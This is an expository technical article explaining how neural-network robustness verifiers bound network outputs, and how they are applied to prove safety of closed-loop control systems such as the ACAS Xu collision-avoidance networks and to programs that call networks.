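# Using neural-network robustness verifiers to prove the safety of systems that contain neural networks

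## What a robustness verifier computes, and what a control system is

A robustness verifier is a computer program that proves that small changes to an input cannot change a neural network's answer. Much of the work on these programs developed around image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can change the label. Engineers now also use neural networks to steer aircraft, cars and robots. Such a machine should never enter a dangerous state, however many decisions the network makes, so a safety proof has to cover the network and the machine together.

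Robustness verifiers are still a sensible place to start, because most of their methods are not specific to robustness. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes its verifier as a "general-purpose bounding engine for nonlinear functions". Given a function and a set of inputs, the engine computes limits that the function's outputs cannot cross.

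### Local robustness and its proof

A neural network is a function that maps lists of numbers to lists of numbers in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds constants, and applies a nonlinear function to each result. In a ReLU network, that function is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Everything else in the network is linear, so the whole network is piecewise linear, meaning its graph consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. A classifier outputs a score for each possible label, and its answer is the label with the highest score.

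Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, takes a handwritten 7 as an example, an image of 28 × 28 grey pixels with each pixel a number between 0 and 1. Call the image x and choose a tolerance ε, say 0.1. The network is locally robust at x if it gives the same label to every image x′ in which no pixel differs from its counterpart in x by more than ε. An x′ within that tolerance that receives a different label is an adversarial example, and one of them is enough to refute the property. The permitted images form a box with 784 dimensions, centred on x. (Other measures of distance give other shapes. Under ordinary Euclidean distance the permitted set is a ball, which a box can only enclose with room to spare.)

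The property is local because it concerns only one image and its neighbours, so a network can be robust at this 7 but not at another. Testing still cannot prove it, because the box contains infinitely many images.

A proof has two steps. The first computes a set Y that contains every output the network can produce from inputs in the box X. The second checks that only one label is possible anywhere in Y. If Y consists of one interval per score, the check passes when the lower end of the correct label's interval is above the upper ends of all the others. In Albarghouthi's example, the correct label's score lies in [0.3, 0.4] and another label's score lies in [0.1, 0.2], so the check passes. If the correct label's interval were [0.15, 0.4], the two intervals would overlap and the check would fail, even though the network might be robust.

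A better check bounds the difference between two scores. Albarghouthi also gives an example of this, in which the scores are 2 + a and 4 + a + b, and a and b each range from −1 to 1. Taken separately, the scores range over [1, 3] and [2, 6], which overlap. But the second score minus the first is 2 + b, which is at least 1, so the second label always has the higher score. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, add the subtraction to the network as one more linear layer and bound that layer's output.

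Labels enter the procedure only in that last layer. The rest is the bounding engine, which maps an input set to an output set. Luna is a standalone bounding engine, and LeCates and Wu name nine verifiers that each contain some version of one. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) lists computing the output set and checking whether the label is always the same as two separate problems that one optimisation framework covers. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) writes the general task as N(X) ⊆ ψ, where N(X) is the output set and ψ is any set of permitted outputs. The choice of ψ can express local robustness, or a rule about which way a collision-avoidance network such as ACAS Xu may turn an aircraft.

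### Interval bounds and linear bounds

The engine almost never computes N(X) itself, which has too complicated a shape. It computes an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains all of N(X) and possibly some outputs that the network never produces. Engines differ mainly in the family of shapes they use (an "abstract domain", in the language of program analysis). Two of these families matter most here, and a network small enough to check by hand shows how they differ:

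N(x) = −½·ReLU(x) + ½·ReLU(−x)

The network has one input, two hidden neurons and one output. The second term is zero when x is positive and the first is zero when x is negative, and in both cases N(x) = −x/2. A bounding engine works through the network neuron by neuron, so it does not make this simplification. Let the input set be [−1, 1], for which the true outputs fill [−0.5, 0.5].

Interval bounds give each neuron a lowest and a highest value, independently of all the others. ReLU never decreases, so it suffices to apply it to the two ends of an interval. Both x and −x lie in [−1, 1], hence both ReLU outputs lie in [0, 1]. Multiplying by −½ gives [−0.5, 0] for the first term, multiplying by ½ gives [0, 0.5] for the second, and adding the lower ends and the upper ends gives

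N(x) ∈ [−0.5, 0.5].

That interval happens to be exactly the true range, but it does not record which input produces which output. It allows N(1) to be +0.5, although N(1) is actually −0.5. Albarghouthi illustrates the same defect with a network that computes x + (−x). Its output is always zero, but for x in [0, 1] interval arithmetic adds [0, 1] to [−1, 0] and returns [−1, 1].

Linear bound propagation keeps the connection. It encloses the output between two linear functions of the input, and to get them it first encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. Let z be the number entering the ReLU, and suppose z is known to lie between l and u. There are three cases:

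- If u ≤ 0, the output is 0.
- If l ≥ 0, the output is z.
- If l < 0 < u, then α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope α from 0 to 1.

In the first two cases the neuron is stable and the bounds are exact. In the third case the neuron is unstable. The upper line is the chord joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through the origin with a slope that the engine can set.

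Both neurons of the example are unstable on [−1, 1]. The chord is ½z + ½. Setting the lower slope to ½ gives

½x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ ½x + ½ and −½x ≤ ReLU(−x) ≤ −½x + ½.

To bound N from above, take the lower line for ReLU(x), because its weight is negative, and the upper line for ReLU(−x), because its weight is positive:

N(x) ≤ −½(½x) + ½(−½x + ½) = −0.5x + 0.25.

The opposite choices give N(x) ≥ −0.5x − 0.25. Together, for every x in [−1, 1],

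−0.5x − 0.25 ≤ N(x) ≤ −0.5x + 0.25.

The two lines run parallel to the true function, 0.25 above and below it, so the uncertainty at any given x is 0.5, compared with 1 for the interval.

Li and colleagues say that linear bounds are much tighter than intervals. This is generally true for deep networks, but the example is an exception. The two lines bound the range of N only by [−0.75, 0.75], which is looser than the interval bound. A lower slope of 0 would have produced the bounds −0.25x ± 0.25, which give the exact range [−0.5, 0.5] but follow the function less closely. The best slope therefore depends on what the bounds are for. α-CROWN treats the slopes as adjustable and, as LeCates and Wu explain, tunes them by gradient steps to tighten whichever quantity the user wants to bound. The bounds hold for every permitted slope, so poor tuning can make them looser but not incorrect.

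In a network with many layers, the engine works backwards. It starts with the output written as a linear combination of the last layer's ReLUs and replaces each ReLU with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its coefficient. It then substitutes the weights of the layer before, which is exact, and repeats both steps until only the network's input remains. Each replacement needs the limits l and u for its neuron, which the engine can get by running the same procedure on the part of the network that leads up to that neuron. According to Li and colleagues, one backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. Engines of this kind now handle large networks. Singh and colleagues ran one on VGG-16, an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons, while the largest network that any competing implementation of the same analysis completed had about 968,000.

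### Branch and bound, and the three verdicts

A verifier is sound if it never reports "verified" when the property is false, and complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) treats these as the most important way to classify verifiers for safety. Bounds like those just derived are sound because the set they describe contains every real output, but they are not complete on their own.

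Suppose the property is that N(x) ≤ 0.6 on [−1, 1]. This is true because N never exceeds 0.5, but the proof fails because the linear bounds above allow values up to 0.75. This is a false alarm, meaning a failure to verify a true property because the over-approximation is too loose.

Branch and bound is the standard remedy. The verifier splits the undecided problem into smaller ones, bounds each, discards those it can prove, and splits the rest again. In this example, it can split [−1, 1] at zero. On [0, 1], the first neuron's input is never negative and the second's is never positive, so both neurons are stable and both linear bounds become exactly −0.5x. The same happens on [−1, 0]. The largest value across both halves is 0.5, so the property holds.

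That split divided the input set. A verifier can also split on a neuron, treating "the number entering this ReLU is negative" and "it is not" as two cases. The two ways of splitting coincide in the example, but in general they suit different problems. Everett points out that halving every one of n input dimensions makes 2ⁿ pieces, which is far too many for the 784 pixels of a small image but manageable for a controller that reads four or five numbers. For images, splitting on neurons usually works better. However, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) explain in *Closing the Loop* that plain linear bound propagation cannot pass the new condition on one neuron to the bounds on the rest of the network, so the split may tighten them very little. A method called β-CROWN adds the condition to the calculation with an adjustable multiplier β. The verifier α,β-CROWN is named after those multipliers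 and the slopes α.

Branch and bound can be complete because a ReLU network has finitely many neurons, so splitting on them must end. Once every neuron is fixed as active or inactive, the network is a single linear function on what remains of the input set, and a linear program can settle the case exactly. But exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes a search tree that grows exponentially as splitting continues. Much of the skill is in choosing splits that keep the tree small. One rule that Li and colleagues use for input splits is to multiply the width of the box in each dimension by the steepness of the current linear bound in that dimension, and to cut where the product is largest. Graphics processors also help, because they can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once.

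The user sets a time limit, and each run ends in one of three verdicts. Li and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which the verifier first searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradient towards a violation. If it finds one, the verdict is "falsified", and the user can confirm it by running that input through the network. For the claim N(x) ≤ 0.4, x = −1 is a counterexample because N(−1) = 0.5. If the search finds none, the verifier tries a single round of bound propagation, then branch and bound. If the bounds prove the property on every piece, the verdict is "verified". If time runs out first, the verdict is "unknown", which is not evidence of a violation. The property may be false, or the bounds may still be too loose to prove it.

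Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results of the field's annual competition in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and refuting it in 1,182. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. Despite this penalty, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample, including the winner, which gave one. Even when a method's bounds are mathematically sound, the program that implements it can have bugs. The program also computes with rounded numbers, and LeCates and Wu note that Luna's guarantees, like those of other leading tools, hold only up to floating-point rounding.

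### Plant, controller and closed loop

In control engineering, the plant is the physical process to be controlled, such as an aircraft in flight or the glucose in a patient's blood. The state is the list of numbers that describes the plant at a given moment, such as position, speed and heading. A controller reads the state, or a sensor's estimate of it, and chooses an action. The action changes the state, the controller reads the new state, and the cycle repeats. The plant and controller together form a closed loop. A robustness verifier checks the neural network by itself, which is called open-loop verification.

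Akinwande and colleagues give a formal version in which time advances in steps of length δ. From a state x, the possible next states are

x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + e)·δ.

Here F(x) is how the plant would move if left alone, u(x) is the command the network outputs, B describes how that command acts on the plant, and e is any disturbance, such as wind, within stated limits.

The running example needs very little of this. Let the small network N be the controller, and let the plant be

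x⁺ = x + N(x),

where x⁺ stands for the state after one step. In the general formula, F is zero, B and δ are both 1, and there is no disturbance. One can picture a cart on a straight track, with x its distance from a mark and N(x) the displacement that the controller orders. The cart starts somewhere with |x| ≤ 1. Beyond 1.2 on either side the track ends, so every state with |x| > 1.2 is unsafe.

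The reachable set at step t contains every state that the closed loop can be in at that step, given the starting set R₀. R₁ contains every state that one step can produce from R₀, and so on. The unsafe set contains the states that the system must never enter, and it may change over time, as it would for a car among other moving cars. The horizon is the number of steps T, or the length of time, that a proof covers. The system is safe up to its horizon if none of R₀, R₁, …, R_T shares a state with the unsafe set, but this does not establish that it is safe afterward. Akinwande and colleagues also define the property that every run eventually arrives in some goal set.

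Exact reachable sets are infeasible to compute for most plants with a neural controller, for much the same reason that exact output sets are. A proof can instead use an over-approximation, which is a larger set that contains R_t. If the larger set has no state in common with the unsafe set, then neither does R_t. The controller's output helps to determine its next input, so an error in the bounds at one step enlarges the input set at the next. Everett singles out this difficulty, which does not arise for a classifier.

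We can work out the exact answer for the example by hand. Since N(x) = −x/2, the closed loop is x⁺ = x/2. The state halves at every step, so the reachable set shrinks from [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5] to [−0.25, 0.25], and the cart never reaches 1.2. The system is safe at every horizon, so a method that fails to prove it safe has raised a false alarm.

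## Checking the network alone for safety instead of robustness

The simplest way to use a robustness verifier for safety is to run it unmodified on a different property. An engineer specifies a set of inputs and the acceptable outputs, and the verifier searches for an input in the set that produces any other output. The earlier claim that N(x) ≤ 0.6 on [−1, 1] is a property of this kind, since it involves no label and no perturbed example. Safety properties differ from robustness properties in what the query contains and in how much a proof establishes.

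### What changes when the property is safety

A robustness query covers a small box around an example, such as an image of a 7. A safety query covers the whole region of system states, such as positions, speeds and headings, where the requirement applies. For the cart this is the interval [−1, 1], and for an aircraft it can be every encounter within ten miles. These regions are wide but usually have few dimensions, so splitting the input set is often practical for a verifier.

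A safety query also has no correct label. If there is an obstacle straight ahead, turning left and turning right may both be fine. To prove robustness, the engine must show that one label beats every rival throughout the input region, and it can bound the margin over each rival separately. To prove that the network never chooses straight ahead, it must show that at least one other action scores better at each input, though that action can differ between inputs. If no single alternative wins over the whole region, the verifier can split the region until one alternative wins on each piece.

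The condition may depend on the input as well as the output. After one step the cart is at x + N(x), and it stays on the track if

−1.2 ≤ x + N(x) ≤ 1.2.

An output of 0.5 is harmless at x = 0 but sends the cart off the track at x = 1, and a fixed list of permitted outputs cannot express this dependence on x.

The last difference is that a controller acts repeatedly, and its actions affect the states it reads next. A turn that is harmless for one second may be fatal if the controller continues it for a minute.

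### Robust but unsafe, safe but not robust

Robustness of the controller does not imply safety of the system, or vice versa. Take the plant x⁺ = 1.5x + u, where u is the controller's output, and suppose the track again ends at x = ±1.2. A controller that outputs 0 for every input is perfectly robust, because changing the input never changes the output. But from x = 1, the next state is 1.5, which is off the track.

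For the other direction, picture a robot driving towards a pillar. Its controller chooses between "pass on the left" and "pass on the right", and picks whichever side the robot is already on, however slightly. Both routes are safe, and after the first step the robot is further to the same side, so the controller repeats its choice. On the centre line, however, the smallest nudge changes the answer, and the controller is not locally robust there for any tolerance ε. (The example needs a discrete choice. If the controller instead set a steering angle that varied continuously with position, then somewhere between left and right it would have to steer into the pillar.)

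Any controller that gives more than one kind of advice has boundaries like this one. A robustness failure at a boundary shows where the advice changes, but not whether the advice on either side is dangerous.

### Ten requirements for a collision-avoidance system

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, became the standard test of this approach. It tracks a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and gives its own aircraft, the ownship, one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. Its designers stored precomputed advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft hardware had enough memory for it. As an experiment, researchers trained 45 small neural networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes, to imitate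 the table.

Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and τ, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Its inputs are the distance ρ and angle θ to the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the ownship's, and the speeds of both aircraft. It has 300 ReLU neurons and gives every advisory a score, and the lowest score marks the best one.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote ten requirements for these networks, φ1 to φ10, in *Reluplex*. Engineers had previously tested the system on 1.5 million simulated encounters but had not proved it safe. The paper's verifier, also called Reluplex, predates the bounding engines of the previous section and extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets some of the ReLU equations be false during the search and repairs them one at a time. It splits a neuron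 into two cases only when repeated repairs have failed to fix its equation.

Requirement φ3 concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and approaching. In feet, radians and feet per second, its input region is

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960,

and throughout that region "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. In other words, the network must order some turn, and any of the four turns will do. Reluplex proved φ3 for all 42 networks that Katz and colleagues tested, in just under eight hours altogether.

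The other results were more mixed, and the failures are instructive:

- φ8 permits two advisories. When the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network must either repeat it or report clear of conflict. Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither. The input confirmed a disagreement with the lookup table that had also appeared in simulations, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.
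- φ7 forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large, over the entire range of distances, angles and speeds. Reluplex ran out of time on it.
- φ2 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the ownship, and requires that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score. It failed on 35 of 36 networks. The researchers later judged this acceptable, because the networks lean strongly towards repeating their previous advisory.

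The result for φ2 shows that when a safety requirement fails, either the network or the requirement may be wrong, and only someone who understands the system can decide which. Checking robustness mostly avoids this difficulty.

Katz and colleagues tested robustness separately, at five points in one network. At three of the points, the advisory stayed the same for every tolerance up to 0.1. At the other two, it changed within a tolerance of 0.05, though not within 0.025. These results do not show whether either advisory would have been wrong. The counterexample to φ8, however, was a definite error that the developers could act on.

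The case for checking the network alone is strong. The engineer needs no model of the aircraft, so a mistake in one cannot undermine the proof. A counterexample is a single input, which the developers can add to the network's training data. Every improvement in robustness verifiers also improves these safety checks without extra work. Reluplex needed about 50 hours to prove φ6 for a single network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of the same ten requirements, expanded to 186 problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each.

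The approach also applies beyond vehicles. Verily, a tool that Kazak and colleagues presented in 2019, checks learned networking systems by passing queries about their networks to the verifier Marabou. The competition has a similar benchmark, NN4Sys, which includes networks that choose the bitrate of a video stream. One of its requirements is monotonicity, which means that a larger input must produce a larger output. This requirement compares two runs of the network and doesn't involve a label.

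### What the standard format can express

Most verifiers accept properties in a shared format, VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file states the conditions for a counterexample, and the property holds if the verifier shows that no counterexample exists. For φ3, the file contains the bounds on the five inputs and four inequalities that put the score of "clear of conflict" at or below each of the other scores. In the version used at the 2025 competition, a file could combine conditions on both inputs and outputs with "and" and "or", so it could express robustness, regions made of several boxes, and requirements with more than one acceptable answer.

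About ten of the competition's 25 benchmarks test a property other than whether the label stays unchanged. The table lists the main ones, as Kaulen and colleagues describe them.

| Benchmark | What the network does | What the verifier must prove |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | advises an aircraft on turns | the ten requirements of Reluplex |
| NN4Sys | locates database records, estimates the size of query results, sets video bitrates | prediction errors stay within limits; larger inputs give larger outputs |
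| Collins RUL CNN | estimates how long an aircraft part will last | estimates fall in an expected range and move in the right direction (plus some robustness) |
| ml4acopf | proposes settings for a power grid | the settings break the grid's physical and operating limits by no more than a tolerance |
| LinearizeNN | steers a taxiing aircraft | the output stays close to a given linear function of the input |
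| cGAN | generates a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance | the distance read back from the image matches the request |

Two others, cersyve and LSNC-ReLU, concern certificates of safety or stability, and a few more are synthetic tests of the verifiers themselves.

The competition also gives some evidence that tools developed largely for robustness do well on other properties. In its main track, the best tool on each benchmark received the maximum 100 points. When the organisers allowed a rounding tolerance of one millionth in checking counterexamples, α,β-CROWN scored the full 1,600 points over 16 benchmarks, so no other tool beat it on any of them, including ACAS Xu and NN4Sys. It won again in 2026.

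Even an unmodified verifier can require changes to the network. VNN-LIB had no trigonometric functions, so ml4acopf built the power grid's equations into the network file as extra layers. Some learned database indexes use one network to choose which of several others to run. Verifiers handled this selection poorly or not at all, so NN4Sys trained a single larger network instead, and a proof about that network does not carry over to the original index.

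Conditions that tie the output to the input caused more trouble. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, studied a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. They divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and approximated the network in each cell by a linear function plus a margin of error. The verifier then had to confirm

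A·x + b + U_lower ≤ N(x) ≤ A·x + b + U_upper

for every x in the region where that approximation was meant to hold. Here A and b define the linear function, and the two values of U set the margin. The tools did not accept a condition on x and N(x) together. For α,β-CROWN, the researchers added a connection that copies the input directly to the output layer, which turns the requirement into an ordinary condition on outputs.

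Even so, α,β-CROWN and a second verifier, nnenum, failed to settle about 80% of the cells. Most α,β-CROWN queries timed out even with a 12-hour limit, and most nnenum queries ended in errors. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues suspected that the joint condition was the cause but did not test this separately. Their queries became the LinearizeNN benchmark.

Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB removes some of these restrictions. Daggitt (2025) announced in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* that it supports queries with several networks, several inputs and outputs, and conditions on hidden layers. Comparing networks previously required workarounds. For example, Katz and colleagues had to place two copies of a network side by side to check robustness at every input at once.

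The new version also has a formal grammar and a formal semantics, which defines mathematically what each query means. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) explains that this semantics is awkward to define because ONNX, the usual file format for networks, has no formal semantics of its own. The standard therefore lists what any network format must supply and defines the meaning of queries in terms of that list. Its designers checked the whole definition for consistency in Agda, a program for writing machine-checked proofs.

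The format describes networks, and the additions that Daggitt lists include neither a plant nor the passage of time. Users can still build a plant into the network file, as the designers of cersyve did.

### The closed loop that collides

The main objection to checking the network alone is that a system can satisfy every requirement on its list and still crash. In one encounter covered by φ3, two aircraft 1,800 feet apart approach head-on at 980 and 960 feet per second. They close at about 1,940 feet per second and meet in less than a second, and in that time even a strong turn moves the ownship only about 20 feet sideways. If they are at the same altitude, no advisory can keep them 500 feet apart, the usual threshold for a near mid-air collision, even though the proof of φ3 shows that the networks respond sensibly.

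Katz and colleagues left it to future work to establish whether following the networks' advisories avoids collisions. Bak and Tran (2022) studied this question for the same family of 45 prototype networks in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*.

Bak and Tran's assumptions favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory exactly and immediately, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. A collision means that the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. For simplicity, Bak and Tran checked for collisions once per second, when the system issues its advisory.

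The method does not use a bounding engine. It begins by rounding the state to a grid before the network reads it, with steps of, say, 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. The rounded system can present only finitely many different inputs to the networks, so simply running them reveals every advisory they can give. The analysis then works backwards from the collisions:

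1. Divide all collision states into small pieces. The first attempt used 1,267,200 of them.
2. For each piece, compute exactly which states could have led to it one second earlier under a given advisory.
3. Run the networks on the grid cells that contain those earlier states, and keep only the cells in which a network really gives that advisory.
4. Repeat from the cells that remain. If none remain, the piece is unreachable. If the trail leads back to an aircraft separation of more than 60,760 feet, where the system has not yet become active, the rounded system has a path from a normal starting state to a collision.
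5. Replay that starting state in the original system, without rounding. If the collision disappears, make the grid finer and try again.

The replay matters because rounding changes the controller, so a collision found in the rounded system may not occur in the original. A collision that also occurs in the replay is a failure of the original networks under the stated assumptions.

The search usually found one within a minute. In the most troubling case, the ownship flies at 114 feet per second (78 miles per hour) and the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second. The ownship has already cleared the intruder's path and would be safe if it flew straight on. When the two are about ten miles apart, the system orders a weak right turn. It keeps ordering right turns for the next 54 seconds, turning the ownship almost 90 degrees, back into the intruder's path. The aircraft end up 254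 feet apart.

None of the ten Reluplex requirements applies to any state along this path, because each concerns different speeds, a different relative heading or a different vertical separation. Networks that satisfied all ten could therefore still produce the same path, and a faster or more precise verifier would not change this. It is also hard to see which single advisory to forbid, because the danger comes from where the whole series of turns leads, and a gentle turn with another aircraft ten miles behind looks harmless.

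Another collision involves a slower intruder, flying at 390 feet per second. Shortly before the crash, the advisory switches from "weak left" to "strong right" just as the angle θ passes from −π to π. Both values mean directly behind the ownship, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. An ordinary robustness check could easily miss it, because a small box around θ = π contains no values near −π.

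The finding is limited to early prototype networks. Bak and Tran did not analyse the lookup table, so their result does not show whether it has the same faults. Many of the collisions involve a slow ownship and a very fast intruder, a combination within the system's stated operating range but presumably rare in practice. Random simulation over that whole range, with both aircraft at the same altitude, produced about 17 collisions per 1.5 million encounters. In one of the faster cases, with the ownship at 964 feet per second, the final separation was 498.5 feet, barely inside the threshold.

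Bak and Tran also proved the rounded system safe under narrower conditions. When the ownship's speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the system never collides with any intruder in the operating range. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It does not extend to the original networks, but it would apply to an aircraft whose controller included the rounding step. Bak and Tran suggest adding this step as a route to certification, with a loss in performance that is usually small.

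One could extend the open-loop requirements with a rule against right turns in the states where they lead to a collision. Finding those states requires the equations of motion as well as the network, because someone has to follow the motion of both aircraft through many advisories. *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and colleagues, 2022) does this type of calculation for a ground vehicle near two obstacles. It uses linear bounds on the network, of the kind that a robustness verifier computes, to enclose all the states from which the controller would steer the vehicle into an obstacle within two seconds.

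## Calling the verifier from an analysis of the surrounding program

In a working system, a neural network is usually one function call inside a larger program. The program reads the sensors, prepares the network's inputs, calls the network and turns its output into an action, often after its own checks. This code determines which inputs the network receives and what effects its outputs can have, so analyzing the code and the network together can prove properties that checking the network alone cannot.

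Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks*, built such an analysis for C programs. They made an existing program analyser, Crab, run the bounding engine of a robustness verifier at every call to a network. They called this combination neuro-aware program analysis and tried it with the engines of two verifiers, ERAN and DeepSymbol.

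### Why each half needs the other

One of their examples is a program that controls a car's acceleration. It gives a network the car's speed, its direction and a laser scan of the surroundings, then applies the acceleration the network returns. The engineer wants to prove that the speed never exceeds some limit.

An ordinary program analyser cannot follow the network's computation, so to stay sound it must assume the call can return any value. The car might then accelerate at full power on every pass through the loop, so the analyser cannot rule out any speed. A bounding engine can bound the acceleration for a given set of inputs, but without the program that set must include every speed, even speeds the car never reaches. The possible speeds and accelerations depend on each other, so neither tool can finish its analysis before the other.

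For ACAS Xu, engineers avoided this problem by writing an input region into each requirement by hand. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) classes such checks as "step-wise" because they cover one action at a time and leave out what happens afterwards. According to the survey, safety and robustness may coincide at that level. If a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, proving that no small sensor error makes the network choose "forward" may amount to proving the network robust at that state. Neuro-aware analysis instead computes the input region from the program, and recomputes it on each iteration of the loop.

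### Abstract interpretation of programs

Both halves use abstract interpretation, which proves facts about every run of a program by computing with sets of values instead of single values. Urban, a researcher at Inria and the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, compares this in a set of slides to rounding every price on a shopping bill up to a whole euro. The rounded prices are easier to add and their total is never too low, but it can cause a false alarm when the shopper has only just enough money.

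A program analyser does something similar for each statement. It keeps an abstract state, such as one interval per variable, that contains every value the variables can have at that point in any run. If x lies in [0, 4], then after x := x + 1 it lies in [1, 5]. Where the program branches, the analyser follows both branches, then merges the results into one state that contains both.

Loops need more work because the number of iterations is not known in advance. The analyser pushes the abstract state through the loop body, merges the result with the state at the start of the loop, and repeats. When another pass adds nothing new, the analyser has reached a fixpoint, and the resulting state is an invariant of the loop. In some loops the intervals would grow forever, so the analyser uses widening, which jumps to a much larger set (for example, by dropping an upper limit) to make the process stop.

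A bounding engine pushes a set through a network's layers much as a program analyser pushes one through a program's statements, so the two can be combined. Christakis and colleagues describe the engine as an additional abstract domain for the analyser, with the network call as its only operation.

### The rule for a network call

Write the call as o := nn(i₁, …, iₙ), where i₁ to iₙ are the program variables passed to the network and o is the variable that receives the answer. Let d be the abstract state just before the call. The crude rule that lets the network return anything is forget(d, o), which deletes all information about o and keeps the rest. Christakis and colleagues replace it with five steps:

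1. Project d onto the inputs, dropping every other variable.
2. Convert the result into the form that the engine accepts.
3. Run the engine, which returns a set d′ containing every possible answer.
4. Forget the old value of o in the original state d.
5. Convert d′ back into the program analyser's form and intersect it with the state from step 4.

As a formula, the state after the call is

forget(d, o) ⊓ convert⁻¹(d′),

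where ⊓ keeps only the states that both sides allow. If d is empty, the program can never reach the call, and the result is empty too. The old o has to go because the call overwrites it, while every other variable keeps its bounds because the call changes nothing else.

Converting a set to the engine's form or back may add points but must not remove any. If the program analyser and the engine are both sound, this condition is enough to make the combination sound.

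The cart program from earlier sets x to some value in [−1, 1], then repeats o := nn(x) and x := x + o, with an assertion that |x| never exceeds 1.2. Suppose the analyser keeps one interval per variable. It passes [−1, 1] to the engine and gets back [−0.5, 0.5], the exact range of the network's output. Adding the intervals puts x in [−1.5, 1.5], so the analyser reports that the assertion may fail. This false alarm arises because separate intervals for x and o cannot record that o is negative whenever x is positive, not because the engine's output bounds are loose.

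If the analyser now keeps two separate cases, x in [−1, 0] and x in [0, 1], and calls the engine on each, the engine returns [0, 0.5] and [−0.5, 0]. The new positions are [−1, 0.5] and [−0.5, 1], which both lie inside the loop's starting interval, [−1, 1]. The analyser has therefore reached a fixpoint after one pass, so the cart is safe for any number of steps.

The rule also lets the engine succeed when one input region has two possible labels. A robustness check would fail in this case, but the analysis follows the program under both labels, and the proof fails only if one of them later leads to an unsafe state.

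Christakis and colleagues point out that the rule works with any sound analysis that takes a set of inputs and returns a set containing all the outputs. A newer engine such as Luna could therefore replace ERAN or DeepSymbol.

### Losing the proof in conversion

A proof can easily fail at step 5, even when the engine's result is exact. Suppose the network chooses among eight moves, numbered 0 to 7, and the engine shows that only moves 1 and 7 are possible. If the program analyser can store only one interval for o, the smallest that contains both is [1, 7], which adds five moves that the network never makes. If the numbers run clockwise round a compass, with 0 for north, the network always chooses northeast or northwest, but the interval also allows due south.

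This happened in the experiments, so Christakis and colleagues had Crab use a domain called Boxes, which can store intervals combined with "and" and "or". Boxes stores the result of the call as "o = 1 or o = 7", without adding other values.

A similar loss can occur on the way into the network. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) describe an input that means "No" or "Yes", which the network receives as 0.0 or 1.0. The query usually allows everything from 0.0 to 1.0, so the verifier also has to prove the property for values such as 0.97, which mean nothing in the program. Listing the two values separately would be exact, but each option added with an "or" greatly increases the computation needed for verification. The paper's term for this mismatch between a program's values and a network's vectors of real numbers is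 the "embedding gap".

Even with Boxes, the analysis was too imprecise, this time because of array reads. The test program stores its map as an array indexed by x and y coordinates. Many analysers summarise a whole array by one or a few abstract values, from which they can conclude only that a cell of the map may or may not contain an obstacle. Tracking each cell separately helps only when the index is a single known number. Otherwise the analyser merges all the cells that the index could refer to. The compiler adds to the difficulty by turning the two-dimensional array into one long list, because finding a cell then takes a multiplication, which is hard to bound well.

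The maps never change once the program has filled them in, so Christakis and colleagues could give array reads their own statement, o := ar(i₁, …, iₙ), and the same kind of rule as network calls. The analyser projects its state onto the indices, lists every combination of indices that the state allows, looks up the actual entries, and converts the set of entries back into its own representation. In their example, the array is {0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13} and the index is between 0 and 6. The lookup returns {0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8}. This set becomes the interval [0, 8], which is enough to prove that the entry is below 13. A summary of the whole array would give [0, 13], which is too wide to prove this.

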